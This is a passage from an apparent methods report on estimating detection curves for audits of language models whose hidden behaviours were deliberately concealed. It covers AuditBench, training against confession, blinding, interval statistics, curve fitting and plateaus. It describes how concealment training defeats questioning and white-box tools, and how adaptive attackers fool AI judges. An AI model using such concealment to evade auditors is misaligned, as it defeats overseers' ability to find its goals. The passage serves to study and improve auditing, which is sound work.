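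At each level of effort, the concealer should try several methods, including those from lower levels, and the testers should publish how many it tried. The ranking of methods also changed from one quirk to another and between the two starting models that Szablewski and colleagues used, which is another reason to take the worst case separately for each model.

Someone also has to decide when the concealer stops training and which version it submits. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues stopped training when the model's compliance with the policy under monitoring had levelled off, without considering the gap they were trying to measure. A concealer in an audit test can likewise use its own checks to choose between versions, as long as the checks count towards its budget. It shouldn't see the results of the real audit unless the budget is measured in rounds of feedback.

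### Keeping the auditor blind

Auditors shouldn't know how much effort went into hiding a model's property, because an auditor who knows that a model received the most effort will look harder or give up sooner. Testers should give the models neutral names, present them in random order with the clean controls mixed in, and supply every model in the same file format with the same instructions. If the auditor is an AI agent, it should start each audit without notes from earlier ones. Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know the level of effort either.

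Testers can check whether this has worked by asking the auditor to guess the rung after each verdict. If it has, and the five rungs are equally common, guesses should be right about 20% of the time. Before the audits start, testers could also compare neighbouring rungs by adapting a test from Wang and colleagues, who showed a language model samples of reasoning about maths problems and asked whether each came from the altered model or the original. Accuracy near 50% means the two models are hard to tell apart.

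Auditing tools need the same protection, because developers can unintentionally tune them to one level of effort. *AuditBench* adjusted its tools on 12 of its 56 models, all with the weaker training against confession, and its published results include some of those 12. For strong concern about animal welfare, for instance, it counts 64 runs per set of tools, 16 on each of four versions of the model, and two of those versions were among the 12. Some of the difference between weaker and stronger concealment may therefore come from tools that fit the weaker kind better. Testers can avoid this by tuning the tools on models whose hidden properties don't appear in the series, with examples at every level of effort.

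### What the two studies would have had to record

*AuditBench* and the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues both have some of the parts of a detection curve:

| Needed for a curve | *AuditBench* | Sheshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total concealment effort, failed attempts included | Not given | Not given |
| Results with no concealment | Confession rates only | Confession rates and two other chat-based techniques |
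| Several amounts of concealment | Two methods, amounts not compared | One amount |
| The same full audit at every level | Yes, at both levels | No full audit |
| Check that the property is present | Yes, but strength not matched | Yes, after every stage |
| Clean controls with the same training | No | No |

Sheshadri and colleagues report results after each of three training stages. The first two stages implanted the objective and only the third concealed it, so the results cover just two levels of concealment: none, and one unstated amount.

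They also tried two techniques that had exposed the original grader-pleasing model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Both techniques revealed the new model's objective before the third stage and almost never afterwards, although that stage had not trained the model against either of them. Training against one kind of questioning can therefore defeat others, but nobody knows how much of that training was necessary. To find out, the researchers would have needed to build separate models with different amounts of third-stage training, record the effort each took, and have auditors examine them alongside clean controls. They would also have needed more than one hidden objective.

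*AuditBench* could have included a level with no hiding effort with little extra work. The researchers had already made the 28 models without training against confession, since they measured how often those models confessed. Auditing each of them 16 times with one set of tools would have taken 448 runs, compared with 11,648 in the main experiment, which used 56 models and 13 sets of tools. The higher levels would have taken more work. For each kind of training against confession, the researchers would have had to record the computing and labour it took, repeat the training at several budgets, and keep the strongest concealment they found at each budget.

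## Estimating and plotting the curve

After auditing a series of models, testers have to turn a table of verdicts into a curve, and the same table can give noticeably different curves. An invented data set shows where the differences come from.

Suppose the testers have 20 hidden properties. For each property, they build one model organism at each of five levels of concealment effort (0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 GPU-hours), which makes 100 models. They run two audit methods, A and B, once on each of these models and on 20 clean controls, four from each effort level. Each method gives false alarms on two of the controls, a rate of 10%.

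| Concealment budget (GPU-hours) | A detects | 95% interval | B detects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58–92% | 19 of 20 (95%) | 76–99% |
| 1 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48–85% | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70–97% |
| 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30–70% | 11 of 20 (55%) | 34–74% |
| 100 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 22–61% | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11–47% |
| 1,000 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 22–61% | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3–30% |

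Over all 100 models, A detects 56% and B detects 55%. These averages obscure large differences between the methods. B is 15 points ahead when nobody has hidden anything, and A finds four times as many properties as B at 1,000 GPU-hours. The near-tie also depends on which rungs the testers chose, since B leads 80% to 67% on the first three and A leads 40% to 17.5% on the last two.

### How uncertain each point is

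The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For k detections among n models, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the 95% interval has the limits

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval contains every true detection rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors. For B, which detected the hidden property in 11 of 20 models at 10 GPU-hours, the interval is about 34% to 74%. With 80 models, the same rate would give about 44% to 65%, so halving the width takes roughly four times as many models.

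The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), can give impossible limits in samples this small. For B's 2 of 20, the interval runs from −3% to 23%, and for B's 19 of 20, the upper limit is 105%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that such intervals perform poorly in small evaluations and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The exact interval is also common and is a little wider than Wilson's, at 32% to 77% for 11 of 20.

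A's and B's intervals overlap at every rung, even at 1,000 GPU-hours. The overlap doesn't show that the methods perform equally well, because both examined the same models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two systems that answered the same questions question by question, which removes the uncertainty about how hard the questions were.

A comparison of two audit methods depends on the models that only one of them caught. Suppose B's two detections at 1,000 GPU-hours are among A's eight. A alone caught six models, and B alone caught none. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 3% of the time. If B's two detections were instead models that A missed, the split would be eight to two, and one at least that uneven would happen 11% of the time. The table is compatible with both cases, so testers need to publish the verdict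 on each model, not just the totals. Even the 3% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a reader who compares the methods at five rungs has five chances to find a difference by luck.

### Repeated runs on one model

An automated auditor can easily examine the same model many times, and treating these runs as independent narrows the intervals. In *AuditBench*, for example, 16 runs on each of the 14 models in a group make 224 runs for each set of tools. If half the runs succeeded and all were independent, the interval would be 44% to 56%.

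Audit runs aren't independent, because some properties are easier to find than others. With only chat access, the *AuditBench* agent identified strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. If every run had the agent's average success rate of 35.5%, each behaviour would turn up in about 23 of its 64 runs, give or take 4.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs on the same model are no more alike than runs on different models, and 1 if all the runs on a model agree. With m runs on each model, the effective number of independent runs is

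(total runs) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the 224 runs carry as much information as 224 / 8.5, or about 26, independent runs. The interval around 50% then extends from about 32% to 68%, nearly three times as wide as the naive one. More runs on the same 14 models would hardly help. One run per model is worth 14 independent runs, four per model are worth about 22, and 16 per model are worth about 26. The total can't exceed 28, however many runs are added.

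The value of 0.5 is only an example, but strong correlations are common in tests of AI systems. Miller found that standard errors on one reading test were three times as large after he accounted for questions that shared a passage. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data from METR, a non-profit that has AI systems attempt each of its software tasks several times. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, either every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

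A few runs per model are still worthwhile because they help distinguish a chance miss from concealment that works. Beyond that, testers should spend the money on more properties. Models that share a property also count as a cluster. If the 20 models on each rung of the invented series came from implanting ten properties in two ways each, and ρ were again 0.5, each rung would give about as much information as 13 independent models.

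To get a valid interval from clustered runs, testers can resample the data at every level. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, describes redrawing families of similar tasks at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and recalculating the result each time. For an audit, the levels would be properties, models and runs. When testers redraw a property, they should keep its results at all five rungs together, because a set of properties that happens to be easy raises the whole curve. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) handles clustered and paired results. No correction, including resampling, can make up for having very few properties. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that the usual clustered intervals were also unreliable on small data sets.

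### Drawing a line through the points

The true detection curve can't rise, so one option is isotonic regression, which finds the curve closest to the data among those that never rise. Neither A's nor B's results rise anywhere, so the fit passes through all the points. If A had detected nine models at 1,000 GPU-hours instead of eight, the fit would average the last two rungs and put both at 42.5%.

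This method assumes very little about the curve's shape except that any rise is due to chance. The rise may instead be real, because the concealer chose a worse method at the higher budget. In that case, the curve should, by definition, use the lowest detection rate so far, 40%. But with only 20 models at each rung, the lowest of several results is often low by luck, so a curve built from these minimums will tend to be too low. Auditing the 100-hour models again would show which explanation is right. The isotonic fit also can't predict detection rates beyond the last rung.

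A smooth curve can, at the price of stronger assumptions. A logistic curve with a free lower limit has the formula

D(b) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (b/m)ˢ).

U is the detection rate at zero effort, and L is the limit that detection approaches as effort grows. m is the budget at which detection is halfway between U and L, and s sets how steeply detection falls. The formula assumes a single smooth drop that is symmetrical around m on a logarithmic axis. It would not fit an audit that fails in two stages, for example if a concealer first defeats questioning and then, at a much larger budget, defeats the tools that read a model's internal activity.

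For A, the values U = 80%, L = 40%, m = 3.2 and s = 0.95 match every measured rate to within 2 percentage points. That isn't much of an achievement, because the formula has four adjustable numbers and there are only five points. The lower limit might just as well be the false-alarm rate, on the assumption that enough effort defeats any audit. With L fixed at 10%, the values U = 80%, m = 95 and s = 0.25 also give a passable fit:

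| GPU-hours | A, measured | Fit with L = 40% | Fit with L = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 63% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 100 | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| 10,000 | not tested | 40% | 27% |

The second fit looks worse, but it stays well inside every interval. Twenty models per rung are too few to distinguish the two fits, which differ by 13 points at the first budget beyond the data. Testers should therefore end the fitted line at the last rung or, if they want to extend it, show both fits.

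### The half-detection budget

The half-detection budget summarises the curve in one number, the budget at which the detection rate has fallen halfway from its zero-budget value to the false-alarm rate. The lower endpoint is the false-alarm rate rather than zero because an audit that can no longer recognise hidden properties will still flag some models.

For A, halfway between 80% and 10% is 45%, which is midway between the measured rates of 50% at 10 GPU-hours and 40% at 100. The rungs are spaced logarithmically, so the interpolation should be logarithmic too, which gives 10^1.5, or about 32 GPU-hours. For B, the halfway level is 52.5%, which is one twelfth of the way from 55% at 10 GPU-hours to 25% at 100. That gives 10^(1 + 1/12), or about 12 GPU-hours.

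By this measure, it takes between two and three times as much effort to defeat A as to defeat B. B's figure is fairly stable. Its half-detection budget would be 16 GPU-hours if B had caught one more model at 10 GPU-hours, and 9 if it had caught one fewer. A's figure is very unstable because its curve is nearly flat where it crosses the halfway level. If A had caught one more model at each of the top two rungs, its half-detection budget would be 100 GPU-hours. If it had caught two more at each, the curve would never have fallen to 45%, and the testers could only say that the budget exceeds 1,000 GPU-hours.

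A's half-detection budget also depends on how the curve is drawn. It is about 25 GPU-hours on the logistic curve with L = 40% and 95 with L = 10%.

Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate also makes the half-detection budget less certain. Two false alarms among 20 controls are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 30%. A's half-detection budget would be about 71 GPU-hours at 3% and about 6 at 30%. Using few clean controls therefore weakens the summary of the whole curve as well as the false-alarm estimate.

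Even the ranking depends on the definition. Detection falls to 50% at 10 GPU-hours for A and about 15 for B, so B would rank higher by that measure. A reaches 50% sooner because it starts from a lower rate. Both definitions are valid. The half-detection budget measures how well an audit keeps its initial ability, while the 50% point measures how much hiding effort it takes to bring the audit down to a fixed standard. Someone choosing between A and B probably cares about the detection rate at a particular budget, which they can read from the curve.

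### Properties that are still detected at the end

The same table can be read property by property, by asking for the smallest budget at which each one escapes detection. If a property that escapes at one budget also escapes at every larger one, the 20 properties divide up like this:

| First escapes | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| At zero effort | 4 | 1 |
| Above 0, up to 1 GPU-hour | 2 | 1 |
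| Above 1, up to 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Above 10, up to 100 | 2 | 6 |
| Above 100, up to 1,000 | 0 | 3 |
| Not by 1,000 | 8 | 2 |

The escaping budgets in the last row are unknown, but if they exist, they exceed 1,000 GPU-hours. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They call such observations censored and use survival analysis to handle them.

The obvious shortcuts for handling the eight properties that A still detects at 1,000 GPU-hours give the wrong curve. If the testers leave these properties out, A appears useless from 100 GPU-hours on, because the other 12 have all escaped detection by then. If they enter 1,000 as the escaping budget for all eight, A's detection rate falls to zero at 1,000 GPU-hours, although A detected 40% of the models there.

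When the testers have audited every property at every rung, the standard survival estimate, Kaplan–Meier, equals the detection rate, so the ordinary curve already treats the censored properties correctly. Kaplan–Meier helps when some series stop early. Suppose the computing budget ran out before the testers could build 1,000-hour models for four of the eight properties that A detected at 100 GPU-hours. A would then detect the property in four of the 16 models at the top rung, or 25%, and the curve would seem to drop from 40% only because some models were missing. Kaplan–Meier multiplies the 40% still detected at 100 GPU-hours by the share of those properties tested at 1,000 that A also detected there. That share is four out of four, so the estimate stays at 40%.

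This works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how hard the property is to hide. The testers may have given up on those four because longer training kept destroying the property. In that case, the four they finished would be a poor guide to the others, and no formula could correct for the difference.

Testing only at the rungs also makes the escaping budgets imprecise. Seven properties first escaped B at 10 GPU-hours, but the testers don't know whether 2 hours would have been enough for some of them. Interpolation spreads these escapes evenly over the step on the logarithmic scale, but that even spacing is a guess. If a decision depends on where detection drops within the step, the testers need to add a rung there.

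### Where to put zero

A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, because each tenfold reduction moves one equal step to the left and never reaches zero. Leaving out the zero rung would remove the curve's starting point, which the half-detection budget depends on.

People often add a constant to every budget before taking logarithms, but the constant is arbitrary and affects any estimate between zero and the first nonzero budget. Suppose a third method detects 90% of models at zero effort and 30% at 1 GPU-hour, with the same 10% false-alarm rate, so that its halfway level is 50%. Its interpolated half-detection budget is 0.59 GPU-hours if the constant is 1 GPU-hour, but 0.21 GPU-hours if the constant is 0.01.

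It is better to plot the zero rung in a separate strip at the left, with a visible break in the axis and no solid line across it. The third method's half-detection budget is then reported as "below 1 GPU-hour", and a tester who wants a more precise estimate can add rungs at 0.1 and 0.3 GPU-hours. The results for A and B don't change, because both methods reach their halfway levels between 10 and 100 GPU-hours.

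### Comparison with METR's time horizon

The best-known summary of this kind in AI is METR's time horizon, which measures capability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which an AI system has a 50% chance of success. In March 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

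METR's March 2026 account of the method describes about 230 tasks, each with a human completion time t. For each AI system, METR fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β the steepness. This is the logistic curve from A's fit with U set to 100% and L to zero. Task length takes the place of the concealment budget, and success the place of detection. To get the horizon at 80% reliability, METR multiplies h by (1/4)^(1/β).

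Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. METR publishes both numbers for this reason.

Results far from the 50% point can also move it. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. Such failures would be nearly impossible under a steep curve, so the fitted curve became shallower and crossed 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, describes the opposite case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved no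 tasks of two to four hours.

An audit fit that assumed 100% detection at zero effort could be distorted in the same way, since B missed the property in one model where nobody had tried to hide it, and A missed it in four. Letting U vary avoids this. METR tried a mild version by capping predicted success at 99.5%. This was one of about a dozen alternatives it tried, including isotonic regression and a survival curve. Reasonable choices lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

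METR's predictions for unseen tasks were most accurate when every AI system had the same β, but this approach would mislead auditors. Two logistic curves with the same steepness and limits never cross, so forcing A and B to share those values would hide the crossing between 10 and 100 GPU-hours, which is the most useful feature of the data.

A single point also doesn't show where the curve is flat. Nguyen and Fithian fitted flexible curves to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's type of fit did. A's half-detection budget has the same weakness, because where the curve is nearly flat, a tenfold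 change in that budget can come from the results on one or two models.

Time-horizon estimates become imprecise near the end of the tested range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and explains that the model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks, few of which were very long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set. Reports should give the same warning when the half-detection budget falls near the top rung.

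METR also explains that a 50% success rate across tasks doesn't mean a 50% chance on each task. On tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In an audit, 50% detection could likewise mean that half the properties are always found and half never are. That would worry a developer much more than a 50% chance of finding each property, because repeating the audit would never reveal the properties it missed.

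Finally, the measurements of effort on the horizontal axis also contain errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the time horizons by 14%. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A detection curve plotted against person-hours would have comparable errors.

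### What a complete plot shows

For A and B, a complete plot would have:

- a logarithmic axis labelled "maximum GPU-hours available for concealment", with the zero rung in its own strip;
- all ten measured rates, with their Wilson intervals and the number of models behind each;
- the 10% false-alarm rate as a horizontal line, with a band from 3% to 30%;
- any fitted curve in a different style from the measured points, ending at 1,000 GPU-hours, with its formula and limits stated;
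- both half-detection budgets with intervals from resampling, and the share of resamples in which the curve never reached the halfway level;
- a mark at the right-hand edge for the eight properties that A still detects and the two that B does;
- a caption giving the number of different properties, the runs per model, the auditor's resources, the limits on the concealer's labour and other resources, and the number of concealment methods tried at each rung.

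A table of verdicts for each model should accompany the plot, so that readers can make the paired comparison and try a different fit.

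## Reading plateaus and crossovers

Method A's detection rate stops falling at 40%, which may mean that nobody can hide certain properties from A. Method B's curve starts above A's and ends below it, so the better method may depend on how much effort goes into hiding the property. Either pattern could change a decision, but either could also be an accident of having only 20 models per rung.

### What makes a curve level off

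Testers should first check that a plateau exists. Even if A detected the same eight properties at 100 and 1,000 GPU-hours, eight is a small sample, and the true chance that a detected property would escape detection after that tenfold increase in effort could be as high as 31% (the exact one-sided 95% limit). A's true detection rate could therefore have fallen from 40% to 28%.

A real plateau can have several causes, and some are much better news for the auditor than others:

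| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Detection has reached the false-alarm rate | Run the same audit on more clean controls from the same rungs |
| The behaviour itself gives the model away | Check what evidence the auditor used, and whether the concealer could have removed it |
| The concealer has run out of ideas | Give a new concealer the same budget |
| The property has faded from some models | Repeat the behaviour check on every model and compare it with the rung below |
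| The extra budget buys nothing that matters to this audit | Run a different audit on the same models |

An audit has stopped working if its detection rate has levelled off at its false-alarm rate. To find the false-alarm rate, testers must score clean models by the same criterion as the models with hidden properties, because the choice of criterion can change the rate a lot. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, had an AI auditor read 50 answers from an unmodified Llama model told not to deny having a goal. The auditor concluded that the model had no hidden behaviour only 8% of the time, so the false-alarm rate by that criterion was 92%. Answers that looked like a confession to a particular behaviour were much rarer. They made up at most 1.5% of a clean control's answers for 12 of the 14 *AuditBench* behaviours, and 16.5%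 for the other two, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment. In that test, a confession rate of 15% would be good evidence of most of the behaviours but no evidence of those two.

A curve can also stay at the false-alarm rate from the zero rung onwards. Mahran predicts this for an evaluator that can't tell the concealed behaviour from ordinary behaviour even at the smallest budget. Such a curve indicates a weak auditor rather than strong concealment. Testers can check this by giving the auditor more time, since extra resources can't lower the best detection rate it can reach.

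Some behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding in *AuditBench*, are hard to hide because the model displays them in ordinary answers. Prasanna and colleagues measured how often the models showed their behaviours in response to everyday requests, and found rates from over 80% for flattery to about 0.01% for a model that praises only Anthropic's researchers. An auditor who reads 20 everyday answers is almost certain to see the flattery, but has about one chance in 500 of seeing the favouritism. Training a model not to confess doesn't change these odds unless it also makes the behaviour rarer. If the rules set a minimum rate for the behaviour, they may therefore also set the height of the plateau.

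Testers can confirm this cause by reading the auditor's successful transcripts. If the evidence is the behaviour itself, they can ask whether the concealer could have removed it. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, study a similar problem in tools that automatically decide whether an attack on a computer system has succeeded. They measured how often an attacker who writes part of the evidence can make a tool confirm an attack that never worked. A rule that looked for suspicious words failed when the attacker wrote only 2% of the text. A rule that relied on records outside the attacker's reach did not fail at any budget, but it lost this protection when the attacker controlled the tested computer. A concealer who trains a model is more like the attacker who controls the computer, because training shapes both the model's answers and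 its internal activity. Evidence outside the concealer's reach would have to come from elsewhere, such as the developer's own copy of the training data.

Concealers who have run out of ideas produce the same flat line. In Fujiyama and Shamim's experiments, an attacker who chose from a fixed list of texts fooled one AI judge in under 1% of cases, even at the largest budget. A search that adapted its text to the judge fooled the same model in 8 of 12 cases, with a median of 79 characters. The first result alone would have made the judge look nearly impossible to fool. The equivalent check for an audit is to give the properties that are still detected to a second concealer who has the same budget and doesn't know what the first one tried.

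Detection can plateau when long training erases the hidden property from some models but not others. Suppose it erases the property from 8 of 20 models, and the audit finds it in the other 12. Detection levels off at 60% because the remaining 8 models no longer have the property, but the plateau can look like partial success against strong concealment.

Published models may not pass a strict behaviour check. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 smaller *AuditBench* models using criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and beat the clean model by a margin whose 95% interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. Flattery and self-promotion were among the failures, so a behaviour that is obvious in one model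 may not be obvious in another. The check doesn't show that training against confession weakened the behaviour in the six models that failed, because Kane and colleagues compared them with a clean model and not with versions from before that training. Anyone testing a detection curve would need to make both comparisons.

If a behaviour check finds nothing, the property may be gone or the check may have missed the situation that brings it out. To help tell which, Kane and colleagues train a small part of the model, typically 3–25% of the adjustable weights, on open examples of the suspected behaviour and measure how fast it learns. Models that already had the behaviour in hidden form learned it more readily than clean controls, even when ten kinds of attempted extraction had shown no difference between them. A model that learns quickly might still have only a trace of the old behaviour that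 never affects what it does, so fast learning is better treated as a reason to look again than as proof that the property is present.

Finally, the extra effort may not affect the evidence the audit relies on. When Prasanna and colleagues pressed the document-trained *AuditBench* models about their goals, those with the weaker training against confession admitted their behaviour in about 22% of answers, and those with the stronger training in 0.3%. But the chat-only agent's published averages imply similar success rates, about 37% on models with the weaker training and 34% on those with the stronger, counting both ways of implanting the behaviours. The agent mostly succeeds by noticing what a model does, so training a model not to confess does little to hinder it.

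A flat curve doesn't prove that nothing changed, and this near-plateau may be an example. Prasanna and colleagues also found that the models with the stronger training displayed their behaviours far more often in response to everyday requests, sometimes absurdly. When asked to tidy up a sentence about a restaurant, the model trained to show concern for animals added a ramble about ingredient sourcing. The stronger training may have made the behaviours harder to detect in one way and easier in another, with little net effect on the agent's score.

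### Method A's plateau

The first thing to check for A is its false-alarm rate, because the other explanations matter only if its 40% detection rate is higher. At 1,000 GPU-hours, A detected 8 of 20 hidden properties and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 clean controls. If A were equally likely to flag a model with or without a hidden property, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 6.5% (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.065). This is weak evidence that A can still detect any hidden properties at 1,000 GPU-hours.

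It is weaker still because only four of the 20 controls went through 1,000 GPU-hours of concealment training. If long training makes any model look suspicious, the false-alarm rate at 1,000 GPU-hours could be well above 10%.

Testing more models would settle the question. If the testers added 80 controls at the top rung and A flagged 10 of all 100 controls, p would fall to about 0.002, but the extra training would take 80,000 GPU-hours. Adding 20 models with hidden properties and 20 controls would take half as many GPU-hours, and p would be about 0.004 if the rates stayed the same (16 of 40 against 4 of 40). The second option would also give a better estimate of the plateau's height.

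On the same models, B's detections dropped from five to two between 100 and 1,000 GPU-hours. This suggests that the last 900 GPU-hours did improve the concealment, but in ways that don't affect A. Three lost detections are thin evidence, though, and those three properties may have faded rather than become better hidden. The testers should repeat the behaviour check on those three models before drawing any conclusion.

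They should also read the transcripts of A's eight successes. If A detected five of the models from the behaviour itself and three from a quirk of the training data, the five detections would probably survive a larger hiding budget, but a concealer who knew about the quirk might hide the other three models without a larger budget. A second concealer could then try to hide all eight with 1,000 GPU-hours. If it hid four of them, the measured curve would fall to 20% at that budget, and the plateau would have been due to the first concealer's limits.

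### Cliffs and gradual declines

A detection rate can also collapse over a narrow range of budgets. Near such a drop, someone who slightly underestimates the concealer's budget could mistake a useless audit for a reliable one.

Fujiyama and Shamim give a rule for telling the two shapes apart. Take the budgets at which the curve has completed 10% and 90% of its total change, b₁₀ and b₉₀. The transition width is

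W = (b₉₀ − b₁₀) / (b_max − b_min),

where b_max and b_min are the largest and smallest budgets tested. They call a curve a cliff if W is at most 0.25 and gradual if it is larger. If the whole transition falls inside one wide gap between tested budgets, they call it unresolved. They also refuse to name a shape unless the total change exceeds a noise floor, the largest of 0.05, 2/n and 2√(F(1 − F)/n), where F is the average rate and n the number of cases at each budget. Of the eight AI judges they tested at 13 budgets, three failed as cliffs, two failed gradually, and three stayed flat.

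With 20 models per rung, the noise floor for A and B is about 22 percentage points. A's fall of 40 points and B's of 85 both exceed it. Whether A's fall is a cliff or gradual depends on the axis. On a linear axis, A completes 10% of its fall at 0.4 GPU-hours and 90% at 64, so W is 0.06 and A has a cliff. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000, the same fall takes up at least half the width, so it is gradual. B is gradual on both axes. A linear axis makes sense for Fujiyama and Shamim's budget, which was a share of the text, from nothing to all of it. Concealment budgets need a logarithmic axis, and testers should say which they used.

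Widely spaced rungs can hide a sudden drop in detection. Suppose an audit detects 90% of models at 10 GPU-hours and 10% at 100. Detection may have dropped suddenly at 12 GPU-hours or declined steadily between the two rungs, and either would give the same two numbers. If the testers join the points with straight lines, a sudden drop between two neighboring rungs in the series 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 GPU-hours would get a W of about 0.27, just enough to pass as gradual. The testers need rungs inside the gap, for example at 18, 32 and 56 GPU-hours. A steady decline would give about 70%, 50% and 30% there, while a sudden drop would keep nearly every rung close to either 90% or 10%.

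The curve can fall gradually even if each property becomes undetectable suddenly, because this may happen at a different budget for each property. A steep drop means that many properties become undetectable at about the same budget, which suggests the audit relies on one clue that they all share. Developers could try to fix such an audit by adding a second, unrelated source of evidence.

### A reversal in AuditBench

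*AuditBench* has the clearest published example of two methods whose ranking reverses as concealment gets stronger. It compares an agent that can only chat with the model to the same agent with a white-box tool, which reads or alters the model's internal activity. On models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, adding a white-box tool raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% across five tools. With the stronger training, agents with these tools did 3.5 percentage points worse than the chat-only agent. On models that learned their behaviour from conversations, the tools barely changed the success rate at the weaker level and lowered it by 3.8 points at the stronger one.

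An extra tool can make an auditing agent perform worse by taking up its attention. In *AuditBench*, steering a model's internal activity towards honesty often made the model report faults it didn't have, and the agents followed those false leads instead of continuing with their own questions.

Prasanna and colleagues consider two explanations for why the other tools stop helping. The stronger training may have taught the models to hide what they know about themselves or damaged that knowledge. They favour damage, partly because of results from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In document-trained models, the tool identified the hidden behaviour 32–41% of the time after the weaker training but only 5–6% after the stronger. They don't rule out better hiding, because when they trained fresh copies of Llama on the strongly trained models' answers, some copies began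 to confess and later stopped, as if they had learned the behaviour first and then learned to hide it.

Under either explanation, the behaviour is still there and harder to find, so the fall belongs on the detection curve. But the explanation affects how well the result applies to other models. A model that deliberately pursues a hidden goal presumably has to represent that goal somewhere, so if the white-box tools failed only because training had scrambled the models' self-knowledge, they might do better on such a model than *AuditBench* suggests.

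The reversal is also less certain than it looks from the averages, because there are only 14 behaviours and one can move an average a long way. On the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the chat-only agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, while the agent with an activation oracle, a tool that describes internal activity in words, succeeded in 14. That gap alone adds 5.8 points to the oracle agent's average for the group. Tuning the tools on weakly concealed models may also explain part of their lost advantage.

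Even if the reversal is real, two levels of training aren't enough to locate it. The white-box tools went from 6.7 points ahead to 3.5 behind, so on a straight line the crossing would come about 66% of the way from the weaker training to the stronger. The amount of effort this represents depends on how much each kind of training took, which *AuditBench* doesn't report. On a logarithmic scale, the crossing would be at about 5 GPU-hours if the two had taken 1 and 10, but at about 94 if they had taken 1 and 1,000. The two kinds of training are also different methods, so there may be no continuous path between them.

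The straight line is also a guess. The advantage might disappear all at once or shrink steadily, and the curves could cross three times. Fujiyama and Shamim ran into the same limit when they planned a study of how security analysts respond to more and less confident labels. Their simulations showed that a study with only two levels of confidence could not distinguish a sudden effect from a gradual one, however many participants it had.

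### Where A and B cross

The invented series has enough effort levels to attempt an estimate of where the curves cross. B leads A by 5 percentage points at 10 GPU-hours and trails it by 15 at 100. Linear interpolation on a logarithmic effort axis puts the crossover a quarter of the way between those two levels, at 10^1.25, or about 18 GPU-hours.

That estimate could easily be off severalfold. If B had caught one fewer property at 10 GPU-hours, the curves would meet there. With two fewer, they would cross at about 6 GPU-hours, and with one more, at about 25.

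Resampling the 20 properties and finding the crossing again each time shows how uncertain its location is. Each resampled property must keep both methods' verdicts at every rung. The result depends on which properties each method caught. Suppose A alone caught four properties and B alone caught five at 10 GPU-hours, while A alone caught five and B alone caught two at 100 GPU-hours. Then A is already ahead at 10 GPU-hours in about 31% of resamples, and B is still ahead at 100 in about 8%. The crossing falls between those two rungs in only about 60% of resamples.

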